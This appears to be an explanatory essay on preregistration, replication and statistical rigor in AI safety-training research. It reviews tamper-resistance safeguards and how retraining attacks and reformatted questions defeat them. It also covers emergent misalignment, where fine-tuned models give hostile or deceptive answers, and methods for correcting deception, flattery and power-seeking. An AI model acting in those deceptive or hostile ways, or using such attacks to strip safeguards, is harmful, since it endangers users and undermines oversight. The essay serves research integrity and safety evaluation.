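Because of these checks, the finding that a 4-bit version of the model was equivalent to the 16-bit original is informative. A 3-bit version lost 0.5 points on English prose and 1.1 on multi-step mathematics. Kaplan also reports that the 220 prompts gave an interval of plus or minus 0.11 points, and that narrowing it to 0.05 would take about 1,100 prompts.

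Statistical significance and importance need separate tests, as one null test shows. When Kaplan repeated the study with a Llama model, the provably identical method scored 0.14 points lower (95 percent interval −0.27 to −0.01). The difference is statistically significant, but the whole interval lies inside the margin.

Researchers can check a test by simulation before they run any model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) simulated its main test twice, once with no effect to see whether the test gave too many false alarms, and once with a planted effect of known size to see whether the test could find it.

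Kaplan's October study applied the same approach to changes in a model's behavior, or disposition drift. The comparison of 40 model versions with themselves was its null test, and the model trained entirely on harmful advice was its positive control. When the study found no drift, Kaplan reported how large a drift the data could have missed:

| Comparison | Measured change | 90 percent interval | Rules out a change of 5 points? |
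|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 75 percent harmful advice against none | −1.2 | −2.9 to +0.9 | Yes |
| The same, with another training seed | −2.3 | −4.3 to 0.0 | Yes |
| Llama, correct advice against no fine-tuning | −2.2 | −8.6 to +4.2 | No |

The second and third rows have almost the same measured change, and neither is significant, but only the second is evidence that little changed. The test of harmful requests was weaker still, because it had 35 questions and could reliably detect only changes of 11 to 23 points.

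Unlike the September study, this one did not fix its margin in advance. Kaplan had used 5 points as a working threshold for "no effect" when planning the experiments but calculated the bounds afterward. Reporting the full interval reduces the problem, because readers can apply their own margin. The intervals for the two Qwen comparisons are also somewhat too narrow, because they leave out differences of up to about 3 points between the servers that ran the models.

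The Qwen model in these comparisons reasoned before answering. When Kaplan switched the reasoning off, the version trained on 75 percent harmful advice scored 30 points lower than the version trained on none. The bound of 2.9 points was a fair summary of how the model behaved with reasoning on, but a company that turned reasoning off to save money would have relied on a test of a different configuration.

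## Would preregistration make safety results more reliable?

A primary outcome or a margin for acceptable loss guards against false findings only if researchers chose it before they saw the results, and readers can rarely check this from the finished paper. With preregistration, researchers publish a dated plan of their hypotheses, data and analysis before they see the results, so anyone can compare the plan with the paper. Leading medical journals have required preregistration for clinical trials since 2005. Many psychologists adopted it in the 2010s, after learning how easily ordinary research habits produce false findings.

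### How ordinary choices produce false findings

*False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) uses the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for the decisions researchers make about when to stop collecting data, which observations to exclude and which measures to combine. If they make these decisions after looking at the data, they tend to settle on whatever gives a significant result, often without noticing.

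To measure how often flexibility produces false positives, Simmons and colleagues simulated 15,000 experiments in which nothing had any effect. The basic experiment had two groups of 20 people. The simulated researcher had up to four kinds of freedom and reported success if any resulting test gave a *p* below 0.05.

| Freedom | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| None | 5 percent |
| Use either of two related outcome measures, or their average | 9.5 percent |
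| Add ten people per group if the first test is not significant | 7.7 percent |
| Adjust for gender, or not | 11.7 percent |
| Run three conditions and drop one, or not | 12.6 percent |
| All four | 60.7 percent |

They also ran a real experiment to make the point. After adjusting for their fathers' ages, students who listened to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" were nearly a year and a half younger than students who listened to another song (*p* = 0.040). Without the adjustment, *p* was 0.33.

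Safety researchers have similar freedom. Suppose a team trains ten configurations that are no improvement on an older model, then tests them against it on three separate sets of 83 prompts. If errors are independent, there is a 22 percent chance on each set that at least one configuration beats the older model by a statistically significant margin. The chance of this happening on at least one of the three sets is 1 − 0.78³, or 53 percent. The team could also change the judge, the rule for ties or the checkpoint.

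Simmons and colleagues proposed disclosure rules that need no registry. Among other things, researchers should state their rule for ending data collection, list every variable they measured and report every condition they ran, including those that failed. A safety paper could meet most of these requirements with a short table of all the configurations, prompt sets and judges that the team tried, but readers would have to trust that the table was complete.

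### What happened when psychologists repeated their studies

*Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) repeated 100 studies from three leading psychology journals. Replication teams used the original materials where they could, asked the original researchers to review their plans, and registered those plans before collecting data. Ninety-seven percent of the original studies had reported a significant result, but only 36 percent of the replications did. The average effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.40 to 0.20.

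The other 64 percent of findings were not necessarily false. The teams had chosen their sample sizes to detect effects as large as the published ones, but significant results from small studies are usually exaggerated, so many replications had less power than planned. Some replications may also have differed from the originals in ways that affected the results. When the collaboration pooled each original with its replication, 68 percent of the effects were significant, but that figure depends on the assumption that the original results were unbiased.

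A larger project by Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioral sciences*, has since found much the same. It tested claims from 164 papers, and 49.3 percent of the papers replicated. The median effect fell from 0.25 in the original papers to 0.10 in the replications. The project tested only positive claims, so the effects would have shrunk somewhat even if nobody had searched for a good result.

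Low power, selective publication and undisclosed flexibility all produce this pattern, and replication rates do not show how much each contributes. Preregistration directly addresses only the flexibility. Registering a test on 83 prompts, for example, does not make the sample larger.

### Do registered studies get different results?

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, reviewed 55 large heart-medicine trials of drugs and supplements that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute had funded. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 percent) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8 percent) published from 2000 onward.

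None of the earlier trials had registered before publication, but all of the later ones had registered on the public site ClinicalTrials.gov, which required them to declare their primary outcome. Kaplan and Irvin found that 12 of the 25 later trials had a significant benefit on a different cardiovascular outcome. If those teams had been free to pick their primary outcome afterward, nearly half of the later trials could have reported a success.

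That is good evidence that declaring an outcome matters, but it does not show that registration caused the whole drop. Every trial changed status on the same date, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also be responsible. Kaplan and Irvin say their design does not allow a causal conclusion, and they mention that ordinary heart care had improved, which leaves less room for a new drug to help.

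The earlier and later trials in their list also differed in what they measured. Roughly half of the earlier trials measured things like artery width or blood pressure, which are easier to change than deaths and heart attacks, while only four of the later ones did. This difference cannot fully explain the drop in benefits, because among trials that counted events such as deaths, heart attacks and strokes, the share showing a benefit still fell from about half to 1 in 21. In addition, 18 of the 25 "registered" trials received their first funding before 2000, the year the registry opened. They registered before publishing but probably not before starting, so they are a weaker test of preregistration than they first appear.

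Psychology has a stricter form of registration called the registered report, in which a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the paper before anyone collects the data, so a disappointing result cannot lead to rejection. Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot (2019), in *Registered reports*, trace the idea to a parapsychology journal in the mid-1970s. In *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021), Anne Scheel and colleagues compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary psychology papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 96 percent of the ordinary papers and 44 percent of the registered reports.

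Researchers may choose this format for ideas they doubt. Many registered reports also repeat earlier studies, but leaving out direct replications only raises the 44 percent to 50 percent, according to the preprint, still far below 96 percent. The comparison still suggests that the ordinary literature is badly skewed, since hardly any field could be right in 96 percent of its predictions and have enough statistical power to confirm them all. It does not show how much of the skew comes from flexible analysis and how much from journals rejecting null results.

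The evidence for ordinary preregistration, in which no journal promises to publish the results, is weaker. *Preregistration in practice* (2023) describes two earlier comparisons in which preregistered psychology papers reported fewer positive results than other papers, 64 versus 79 percent in one and 48 versus 66 percent in the other. In both, the preregistered papers included some registered reports. Its own comparison of 193 preregistered studies with 193 similar studies that were not preregistered did not find fewer positive results or smaller effects in the preregistered group. The preregistered studies did have larger samples and more often included a power analysis, so preregistration may have improved their designs even though it did not change the share of positive results.

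Registration does not seem to make research duller, though some critics feared it would. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers rated 29 registered reports and 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. They judged the registered reports clearly more rigorous and found no difference in novelty. Here too, the registered reports may be more rigorous simply because more careful researchers prefer the format.

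### When researchers ignore the plan

A registered plan protects readers only if someone compares it with the paper. In late 2015, Ben Goldacre's COMPare project made this comparison for every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks. Of the 67 trials, 58 had discrepancies serious enough for the team to write to the journal. On average, the trials correctly reported 76 percent of their registered primary outcomes and 55 percent of their secondary ones, and each added about five outcomes without saying that they were new. The journals published only 23 of the 58 letters.

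In 2023, psychologist John Protzko and colleagues reported in *Nature Human Behaviour* that four laboratories had discovered 16 new effects and replicated most of them. They credited rigorous practices, including preregistration. The journal retracted the paper in September 2024, partly because it falsely stated that the analysis behind its main claim was preregistered. The laboratories had registered their individual studies, but not that analysis. The project's original aim was to test whether effects shrink as researchers repeat them. The researchers agreed that the statement about preregistration was wrong but disputed the journal's other criticisms.

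Both cases are failures of compliance, and both were discovered because there was a public record. COMPare could list the missing outcomes only because the trials had declared them. Without such a record, readers can't tell that a team has dropped an outcome.

### Can registration repair a weak theory or a bad model?

Some critics object to preregistration itself. In *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* (2020), Aba Szollosi and colleagues argued that psychology's main problem is vague theory. If many different results would fit a theory, a successful prediction is weak evidence for it, even if the researchers registered the prediction. The predictions of a precise theory follow from the theory itself, so it does not matter when someone wrote them down. They saw little reason to expect that registering predictions would lead to better theories.

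Berna Devezer and colleagues argued in *The Case for Formal Methodology in Scientific Reform* (2021) that preregistration is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid statistical conclusion. Researchers can let the data guide their analysis and still get valid results if their method accounts for it, as nested selection does for tuning. A test with false assumptions gives wrong error rates even if researchers preregister it.

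The statistical objection applies fully to safety research. A team could register a significance test on 10,000 prompts with one training run per method, follow the plan exactly and still mistake random variation between training runs for an effect of the method. It could also register the use of a judge that scores long answers more harshly than short ones. In both cases, registration would make a flawed test seem more credible.

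The objection about theory matters less for a paper's main claim than for its explanations of ablation results, where a loose story about "learning signals" can fit almost any pattern. A claim that one method produces fewer harmful answers than another is about performance, like a claim that a drug lowers blood pressure, and researchers can test it without a deep account of why it is true.

Lakens argued in 2019 that the purpose of preregistration is to let readers judge how severe a test was, meaning how likely the claim was to fail the test if it was false. Suppose two papers each report a *p* of 0.03 on the same prompt set, but one team registered that comparison in advance and the other tried 20 comparisons and reported the best. The first result is much stronger evidence, but readers need a record of the plan to see the difference. Supporters of preregistration mostly accept that it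 cannot guarantee quality.

### Experiments that cost a dollar

Most of this experience comes from research where collecting data is slow and expensive. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, considers behavioral experiments on language models, such as bargaining games and moral dilemmas. Vaccaro argues that searching for a good result is especially tempting when there are many defensible ways to run a study and each attempt is cheap. Experiments on language models meet both conditions. Experiments on people also offer many choices, but recruiting participants takes time and money. Standard machine-learning benchmarks are cheap to run, but their questions and scoring are fixed.

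The search is also hard to detect. A paper may report results from one model without mentioning that the researchers tried two others, or print a prompt without its dozens of earlier drafts. Publishing the code does not solve this, because the code reproduces only the version that worked.

As a demonstration, Vaccaro tested whether language models show anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move toward a number they have just seen. The experiment had 2,430 versions, which combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and the true answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. Some versions showed a reversed effect, some showed none, and some showed effects well above the usual human range. A researcher could have picked a few versions and reported any of these conclusions. Some of the spread is presumably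 sampling noise.

Safety-training papers fall between benchmarks and these experiments. The prompt lists are often public, but each new configuration takes hours of training. Once the answers exist, though, scoring them again costs almost nothing. Messing paid about $12 for 50,760 verdicts, so a team could cheaply try every combination of five judges, five wordings of the instructions and three rules for partial answers.

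Vaccaro's template for a preregistration adds several items to the usual ones:

- the exact version of each model, the date of access and every sampling setting
- the full text of every prompt, and of the judge's instructions if a model does the scoring
- rules for refusals, failed requests and answers that the software cannot read
- the history of pilot tests, including how many prompts and models the researchers tried
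- every planned robustness check, with a promise to report them all

Researchers can also register in stages, with rules such as making the task harder if a pilot model gets more than 90 percent right. They can explore freely as long as they label the results as exploratory.

The economist John Horton and colleagues argue that preregistration makes sense when experiments are expensive but offers little when each one takes a dollar and half a minute, because readers who distrust a result can try other versions themselves. Vaccaro replies that low cost increases the need for a constraint, because it makes searching for a favorable result easier, and that busy reviewers seldom run the alternatives. Vaccaro is right about reviewers, but low cost does weaken preregistration, because someone can run a one-dollar experiment in the morning and register it in the afternoon. The template asks researchers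 to attest that they have not yet collected data, which makes the consequences of being caught more serious but cannot prevent late registration.

### Testing on a model that does not exist yet

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a way around this weakness. (*P*-hacking means trying different analyses until one is significant.) Researchers develop their procedure on current models, then register it along with precise rules for which future models are eligible. They run the registered analysis on the first eligible model released afterward. Nobody can have secretly run the experiment on that model before registering, because it was not yet available.

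Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks with known answers. In the first, models labeled 100 peer reviews from 2020 as written by people or by AI. The reviews predate public chatbots, so every "AI" label was wrong. In the second, models read pairs of food diaries and picked the day with fewer calories. The later day had fewer calories in about half the pairs. They tried 11 configurations (combinations of prompt wording, format and sampling settings) on 20 models. They counted a configuration as a successful hack if the model labeled at least 3 percent of the reviews as AI, or picked the later day at least 53 percent of the time.

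On the next model, 17 of 23 hacks (74 percent) failed for the reviews and 32 of 44 (73 percent) for the diaries. Thomas and colleagues also registered their own experiment on March 25, 2026. The first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later, and 6 of the 7 hacks that had worked on the previous model failed on it. With only seven cases, the 95 percent interval for that share runs from about 49 to 97 percent.

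These rates should be compared with a baseline, because a lucky result tends to disappear on any fresh test. If a model's answers about the diaries were coin flips, a rerun on 100 new pairs would miss the 53 percent mark 69 percent of the time. In the published results, 24 percent of all 184 usable combinations of model and configuration reached the mark. Among configurations that had just reached it on one model, 27 percent reached it on the next, so an earlier success predicted almost nothing. Most of the diary hacks were probably noise, and a fresh set of diaries would have exposed them about as well as a fresh model. On the review task, by contrast, 12 percent of all combinations reached the mark, but 26 percent of the earlier hacks did so again, so some configurations had a real bias that carried over from one model to the next.

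The protocol's main advantage is therefore that it proves the test was fresh. It also adds little delay, since the median wait for a new model was about ten days. It does not seem to make real effects harder to detect. When Thomas and colleagues altered the diary data to include a true effect, a test on the next model detected it about as often as a second test on the same model did. A dishonest team could still register many plans in private and publish only the one that succeeds, although some registries flag near-duplicates or make all plans public after a delay.

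### Could a training method wait for the next model?

The same protocol could work for a method of safety training, with some changes. The team would register its training code and then apply it to the first eligible model with downloadable weights. The eligibility rules would have to limit the model to a size the team can train. They would also have to set a minimum rate of harmful answers before safety training, because a model that already refuses nearly all harmful requests leaves little improvement to measure.

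The team should register a tuning procedure, with a fixed number of configurations and separate validation prompts, and give the rival method the same tuning budget on the same model. Fixing every setting in advance, as Thomas and colleagues do, would be a mistake here because a learning rate that suits one model can ruin another, so a failure might reflect only bad settings.

If a team spent months adjusting its method based on scores on the 83 Safe RLHF prompts, the method may suit those prompts even when it trains a new model. Having outsiders write new prompts after the registration date would solve this problem, and may well cost less than training another model. Testing a new model would show more about whether the method works beyond the models its inventors used. One model is a small sample for that, so a careful team would name two or three follow-up models and promise to report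 the results for all of them.

### How common is preregistration in AI research?

Preregistration is still unusual in machine learning. *Reproducibility* (2025) notes that AI research venues do not require it and recommends that they should, but acknowledges that researchers who preregister report more stress and longer projects. NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences in the field, hosted a workshop in 2020 where reviewers judged proposals before the experiments were run, but its main program did not adopt the format. Its paper checklist does ask whether the whole project used more computing power than the reported experiments, for example on failed runs, which is a mild form of the disclosure that Simmons and colleagues wanted.

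Vaccaro suggests that conferences should at least ask whether a study was preregistered and, if not, why. Registered reports would fit the field less easily, because conferences decide on papers within a few months and a team that waited for a review before training could find its base model out of date.

Some recent studies adopt parts of preregistration. Kaplan's September 2026 study of cheaper ways to run models fixed its margin for acceptable loss before the run. *Aegix Pulse* (2026), which evaluates a system for writing personalized content, fixed its dataset, evaluator, scoring rules and stopping criteria in advance. It also limited the number of changes to the system and recorded every failed attempt. After seeing the formal dataset, its developers could not tune a later version on it and present the same data as new confirmation. This rule would suit a safety team that releases a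 new version of its method every few months.

### A sample preregistration

The following plan is for an imaginary paper that compares a new safety training method with Safe RLHF. The plan would fit on about a page.

| Item | Registered plan |
|---|---|
| Claim | On a model that neither method was developed on, the new method gives fewer harmful answers than Safe RLHF without refusing many more harmless requests. |
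| Model | The first downloadable chat model with 7 to 9 billion parameters that any of five named developers releases after registration. If it answers under 15 percent of harmful validation requests before safety training, the team moves to the next eligible model. |
| Pilot history | The team tried nine versions of the method on two older models. The best gave 8 points fewer harmful answers than Safe RLHF. |
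| Primary outcomes | The share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, and the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. Each prompt gets one answer at temperature 0.7. A named version of a judge model scores it, using attached instructions that count partial answers as harmful. |
| Prompt set | 3,000 harmful and 3,000 harmless requests. An outside group writes them after registration, removes near-copies and divides them at random into 12 batches, each with 250 of either kind. |
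| Tuning budget | 12 configurations per method, each trained once and scored on 1,000 validation prompts from public datasets. The team picks the one with the fewest harmful answers among those that refuse under 15 percent of harmless requests. It always uses the final checkpoint. |
| Seeds | 12 new training runs per method, with seeds 1 to 12. The two models trained with seed 1 answer batch 1, and so on. |
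| Sample size and power | 12 pairs of runs give 94 percent power to detect a fall in harmful answers from 20 to 14 percent. They give 90 percent power to rule out a 4-point rise in refusals if the true rates are equal at 10 percent. |
| Exclusions | None for prompts or completed runs. A run that crashes restarts with the same seed. If the judge twice gives no usable verdict, a person who does not know which method wrote the answer labels it. |
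| Decision rule | The team claims success only if the 95 percent interval for the change in harmful answers lies wholly below zero and the interval for the change in refusals lies wholly below 4 points. Otherwise, the abstract states that the test did not support the claim. |
| Check on the judge | For each method, people label 100 answers that the judge flagged and 100 that it passed. The paper reports the corrected difference next to the main result. |
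| Exploratory | Results by harm category, disguised requests, other safety weights, larger models and any explanation of why the method works. |

Each pair of runs gives one difference between the methods, and the result is decided by a paired *t*-test on the 12 differences. Because every pair has its own seed and prompts, the spread of the differences includes random variation from both training and the choice of prompts. The power figures assume that runs of the same method vary with a standard deviation of 3 points for harmful answers and 2 points for refusals. For harmful answers, that gives each difference a standard deviation of about 5.4 points and their average a standard error of about 1.6. If these assumptions hold and the two tests are independent, both will succeed 84 percent of the time. A team whose pilot runs vary more would need more pairs.

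The plan takes 48 training runs, half of them for tuning. If each run takes two hours, roughly as long as SACPO's two steps took on Wachi and colleagues' machine, the computing will take four days. The final test needs 12,000 verdicts, which would cost about $3 at the price Messing paid. Halving the number of final runs would save a day but leave only about a 60 percent chance of detecting the fall in harmful answers.

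## Do published safety gains hold up when they are tested again?

Registration can make future results easier to trust, but most published results on safety training come from unregistered studies. The most direct way to check them is to repeat the experiments, which few people have done. The main evidence is one outside re-evaluation of two methods, one benchmark that tests a group of related methods in the same way, one larger replication of a well-known finding, and some checks that teams ran on their own work. None of it repeats the studies that used the 83 Safe RLHF prompts.

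### What a repetition can test

An exact rerun uses the same model, data, code and settings as the original. It can expose a programming error or a missing detail, but it may also repeat a lucky result. Changing the seeds, the sampled answers or the prompts shows whether the result depended on chance. Testing the method on other models or under other conditions shows how widely it works. A method that fails on a new model may still have worked on the old one, so the failure refutes the original claim only if that claim extended beyond the old model.

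Sampling new answers can change a comparison between methods considerably, even if nothing else changes. *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* (2026) presents a method that edits a model's weights directly, and measures how often the edited model answers honestly. When the team sampled every answer again with two more seeds, the honesty rates moved by 0.8 to 4.6 points. The method's lead over a competing method moved more, because both methods' answers changed. On three of the models, the lead in a single run ranged from 0.8 to 11.1 points, and three of the six new confidence intervals included zero.

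The original run had the largest lead, or tied for the largest, on two of those three models. This is weak evidence that the first run was lucky, since it would happen by chance about a quarter of the time. The lead was positive in every run, so its direction replicated better than its size.

### Safeguards meant to survive retraining

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can often remove its refusals with a little further training. Several teams have tried to build safeguards that survive this. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, proposed TAR, which trains a model against simulated attacks. They tested it with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for knowledge useful for making weapons. Guessing gives 25 percent, and an unprotected Llama model with eight billion parameters got 70.5 percent on the biosecurity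 questions. In the current version of the paper, the TAR model averages 35.2 percent after 26 retraining attacks, compared with 61 to 66 percent for four rival safeguards. TAR also lowered the model's score on other subjects from 67.3 to 54.7 percent.

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) retested TAR and an older safeguard, RepNoise, using the original teams' released models and code. The original RepNoise code always presented the training examples in the same order, and the rerun reproduced the published results when it kept that order. Qi and colleagues then varied the order and ran each attack five times. At two of the three attack strengths, the worst run made the protected model almost as harmful as the unprotected one.

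TAR gave a similar result. The TAR paper had reported that two of three attacks failed completely and that the third raised accuracy to about 45 percent. These figures were within the range of Qi and colleagues' five runs, but the most successful run of each attack raised accuracy above 60 percent.

The original numbers were therefore accurate, but they came from one draw out of a wide range of possible results. This variation matters more for a security claim than for an ordinary safety score, because an attacker can try again and needs only one success. If an attack works in one run out of five, an attacker who tries ten times will succeed at least once 89 percent of the time.

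Averaging over different attacks can hide a weakness in the same way. The original paper averaged over 28 attacks, 20 of them variations on retraining with the same data. Only two of the 28 were of the most effective kind. Suppose those two raised accuracy to 65 percent and the other 26 left it at 28 percent. The average would be about 31 percent, close to the accuracy of guessing, even though an attacker who used either of those two would reach 65 percent.

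Qi and colleagues also found that the attacks succeeded more consistently when they used standard training software and slightly different settings. With the first released version of TAR, they did not need to retrain the model. Asking it the same questions in a different format raised its accuracy from about 25 percent to over 45 percent, which showed that the model still had knowledge the original test had failed to detect.

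### What the original teams found

After the re-evaluation, Tamirisa and colleagues looked for the causes and reported two faults. One was that the data meant to preserve the model's harmless knowledge contained much of the material the model was supposed to forget. They cleaned the data and trained new models, which were no longer vulnerable to a change of format. Qi and colleagues confirmed this but found that the new version was too reluctant to answer harmless biology questions.

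The second fault was in the software that shuffled the examples. It ignored the seeds the researchers had set and used a default. As a result, the test attacks presented examples only in orders that had already been used to train the safeguard. The researchers had tested many attacks, but without the variation between runs that a real attacker would produce.

The original paper claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps of retraining, but the current one claims resistance only to hundreds. In five repeats of one attack, the protection held consistently for 500 steps and became erratic after that. Qi and colleagues' reruns lasted 1,000 steps, so their final scores do not directly test the current claim.

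The current average also reflects some tuning to the test. When certain attacks broke early versions of TAR, the team added a shorter attack of the same kind to the training. This lowered average accuracy after all 26 attacks from 44.9 to 35.2 percent. The average therefore partly measures protection against attacks the team already knew about.

The RepNoise team disclosed that its method was sensitive to the random seed before anyone else tested it. According to an appendix to *Representation Noising* (2024), the safeguard withstood much more retraining with seed 17 than with seed 7. All the reported results used seed 42, a common default. The team left averages over seeds out of the main paper "because of this hyper sensitivity", but results that vary this much with the seed are a good reason to report the averages.

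### TamperBench

Papers on these safeguards use different attacks and measures, so their results are hard to compare. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TAMPERBENCH*, put 21 open-weight models through nine kinds of attack, including five versions of one Llama model with safeguards that other teams had released. For each pairing of model and attack, they tried up to 40 settings and reported the one that made the model most harmful without lowering its score on a general exam by more than a tenth. They scored harm from 0 to 1, based on whether an answer complies and how specific and convincing it is.

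Every model, safeguarded or not, had a harmfulness score of at least 0.74 under at least one attack. Hossain and colleagues then themselves applied seven published safeguards to three models. The instruction-tuned Llama model averaged 0.85 across the malicious attacks without a safeguard. Four of the safeguards changed the average by no more than 0.04 on that model and on a Qwen model. Two others left most of the harmfulness and cut the Llama models' exam scores from about 0.4 to below 0.1. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on the instruction-tuned Llama model and had no effect on the other two models.

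Fregonara and colleagues reported the highest of 40 scores, which inflates the reported score. Protected and unprotected models went through the same search, so the comparison between them should be less distorted than the scores themselves. Differences of a few hundredths are still too small to interpret.

TamperBench's result for TAR contradicts the original paper less than it appears to. TamperBench tests whether a model still refuses harmful requests, while TAR's main claim was about removing knowledge. For refusals, Tamirisa and colleagues reported only a modest benefit, with an attack success rate of 63.9 percent after retraining, compared with 72.5 percent for the ordinary Llama model. TamperBench also found a small improvement on that model, but none on two others, so the benefit did not carry over to new models.

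Some designers built their safeguards for weaker attacks. When Hossain and colleagues limited the length of the retraining and used mostly harmless data, a tuned version of the Booster safeguard lowered the harm score from 0.56 to 0.07 on the Qwen model and to 0.41 on a Llama model. That could still keep a company's customers from damaging a model by accident. Under the full-strength attack, no version of the two safeguards the researchers tuned brought the score below 0.82.

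### From 8 questions to 240

Small tests can exaggerate dangers as well as improvements. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on computer code with hidden security flaws, gave hostile or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. Their best-known result came from eight questions they had selected because the answers were interesting. The model gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on those questions and 6 percent of the time on 48 preregistered questions.

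In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) replaced the eight questions with 240 unfinished sentences, 30 for each of eight kinds of misalignment. Each model completed every sentence three times, giving 720 answers, which a judge model scored from 0 to 10. They compared models fine-tuned on insecure code with models fine-tuned on secure code, which separates the effect of the security flaws from the effect of fine-tuning in general.

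The effect in GPT-4o replicated. The insecure version scored 13.4 points lower on the new test's 100-point scale. This gap was 0.60 standard deviations of the individual scores, compared with 0.78 on the original eight questions. When Schreiber and Goldstein ran the older question sets on their own models, the gap was 11.7 points on the selected eight and 6.5 on the preregistered 48. The effect therefore did not depend on choosing the questions after seeing the answers, but doing so made it look nearly twice as large.

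The effect was much less common in other models. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models from four families, with 4 to 671 billion parameters, and planned two seeds for each. Five models showed a significant effect with at least one seed. The table gives the gap on the ten-point scale:

| Model | Parameters | One seed | Other seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 (*p* < 0.001) | 4.42 (*p* < 0.001) |
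| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 (*p* < 0.001) | 1.21 (*p* < 0.001) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (*p* = 0.051) | 2.06 (*p* < 0.001) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (*p* = 0.205) | 2.29 (*p* = 0.010) |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (*p* = 0.192) | 1.00 (*p* < 0.001) |

Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that only 2 of the 12 models are consistently affected, because only those two were significant with both seeds. This criterion is too strict. The last three models changed in the same direction with both seeds, and one missed significance by 0.001. If the two runs of each model had similar standard errors, the differences between seeds have *p*-values of about 0.14, 0.5 and 0.07, so the data do not show that the seed mattered for any of the three. The fairest reading is that two models clearly show the effect and three more probably do.

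For some of the remaining models, the test was precise enough to rule out a large effect. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model had gaps of 0.22 and 0.18, each with an uncertainty of about 0.4. For GPT-OSS-20B, one gap was −1.46 with an uncertainty of about 2 points, so little can be concluded from it. The choice of training data also matters, since all 12 models that Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned on reckless medical advice scored significantly worse on the same 240 sentences.

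They also propose stopping training before the misalignment appears. In the seven runs that showed the effect with insecure code, the last "safe" checkpoint had learned 93 percent of the coding task on average. But they called a checkpoint safe if the insecure and secure versions did not differ significantly, which is weak evidence of safety. They then chose the latest checkpoint that qualified, which favors checkpoints that passed by chance. The stopping point also varied between seeds. For Qwen3-235B it was step 24 of 40 in one run and step 12 in the other, so a developer could not simply reuse the stopping point from an earlier run.

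### Methods that automated researchers found

The most encouraging evidence comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), a study from a fellowship program at Anthropic that built retesting into its design. AI agents invented methods of further training to correct ten faults in small open models, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, wrote a short description of a method, trained the model for about half an hour on one processor and received a score. The description was fixed before the result came back, much as in a preregistration.

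The score combined three to five public benchmarks. A separate program calculated what share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed on each benchmark. It then took the geometric mean of these shares, so a method scored zero overall if it left even one benchmark unimproved. The agents saw scores but never the test questions. The program also rejected methods that clearly reduced the model's general abilities.

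Each winning method was the best of about 150, on benchmarks with about 200 examples on average. If 150 equally good methods each got half of 200 examples right on average, and their errors were independent, the best would look about 9 points better than it was. Using several benchmarks reduces this. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the bias and used three further tests:

1. For each fault, they tested the top method on a benchmark that the agents had never heard of. It beat the untrained model for all ten faults. If the methods did nothing, that would happen about once in a thousand tries.
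2. They took the leading methods, chose the one with the best score on this held-out benchmark, and tested it with Petri, an auditing tool in which one model invents a scenario and talks to the trained model for one, three or five turns. They selected nothing by the Petri scores. The trained models behaved better than the untrained ones for almost every fault and length of conversation.
3. They applied the same chosen methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The improvements on the held-out benchmark and in the audits carried over.

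These tests vary in difficulty. For disguised harmful requests, the held-out benchmark used an unfamiliar kind of disguise and a different grading method. For power-seeking, the held-out benchmark used different games from the same collection that the agents had optimized for. Models from one developer proposed the methods, ran the audits and judged them, so they may share blind spots. But methods that agents had optimized for a single benchmark did not carry over to the held-out benchmarks, which suggests that optimizing for a variety of benchmarks was important.

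The check on general abilities was weaker. It rejected a method only if the confidence interval for its score lay entirely below the untrained model's, which required a drop of roughly 11 to 13 points at these sample sizes. All ten winning methods passed, but they all scored lower than the untrained model on a test of following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. No single drop was statistically significant, but ten drops out of ten are very unlikely to be chance, so the methods that made the models safer also made them somewhat less useful.

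### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods, giving them up to eight hours each. They collected 30 ideas for seven of the ten faults, trained a model with each idea using three seeds, and scored the results the same way. The best automated method beat the best human idea for all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

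This does not show that the agents have better ideas than people, because the agents saw their scores and could revise, while the people submitted one proposal and never learned how it did. The scoring increased the agents' advantage, since an idea that greatly improved three benchmarks and missed the fourth got zero. An agent would notice the zero and fix the problem. The automated result was also the best of about 150 attempts, compared with roughly four human ideas per fault. Chen and colleagues say they do not treat this as a direct comparison.

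In a separate experiment, agents started from a human idea in 30 runs and chose their own in another 30. The two groups did about equally well. This comparison is fairer because both groups could revise their methods, and the result suggests that revising matters more than the starting idea.

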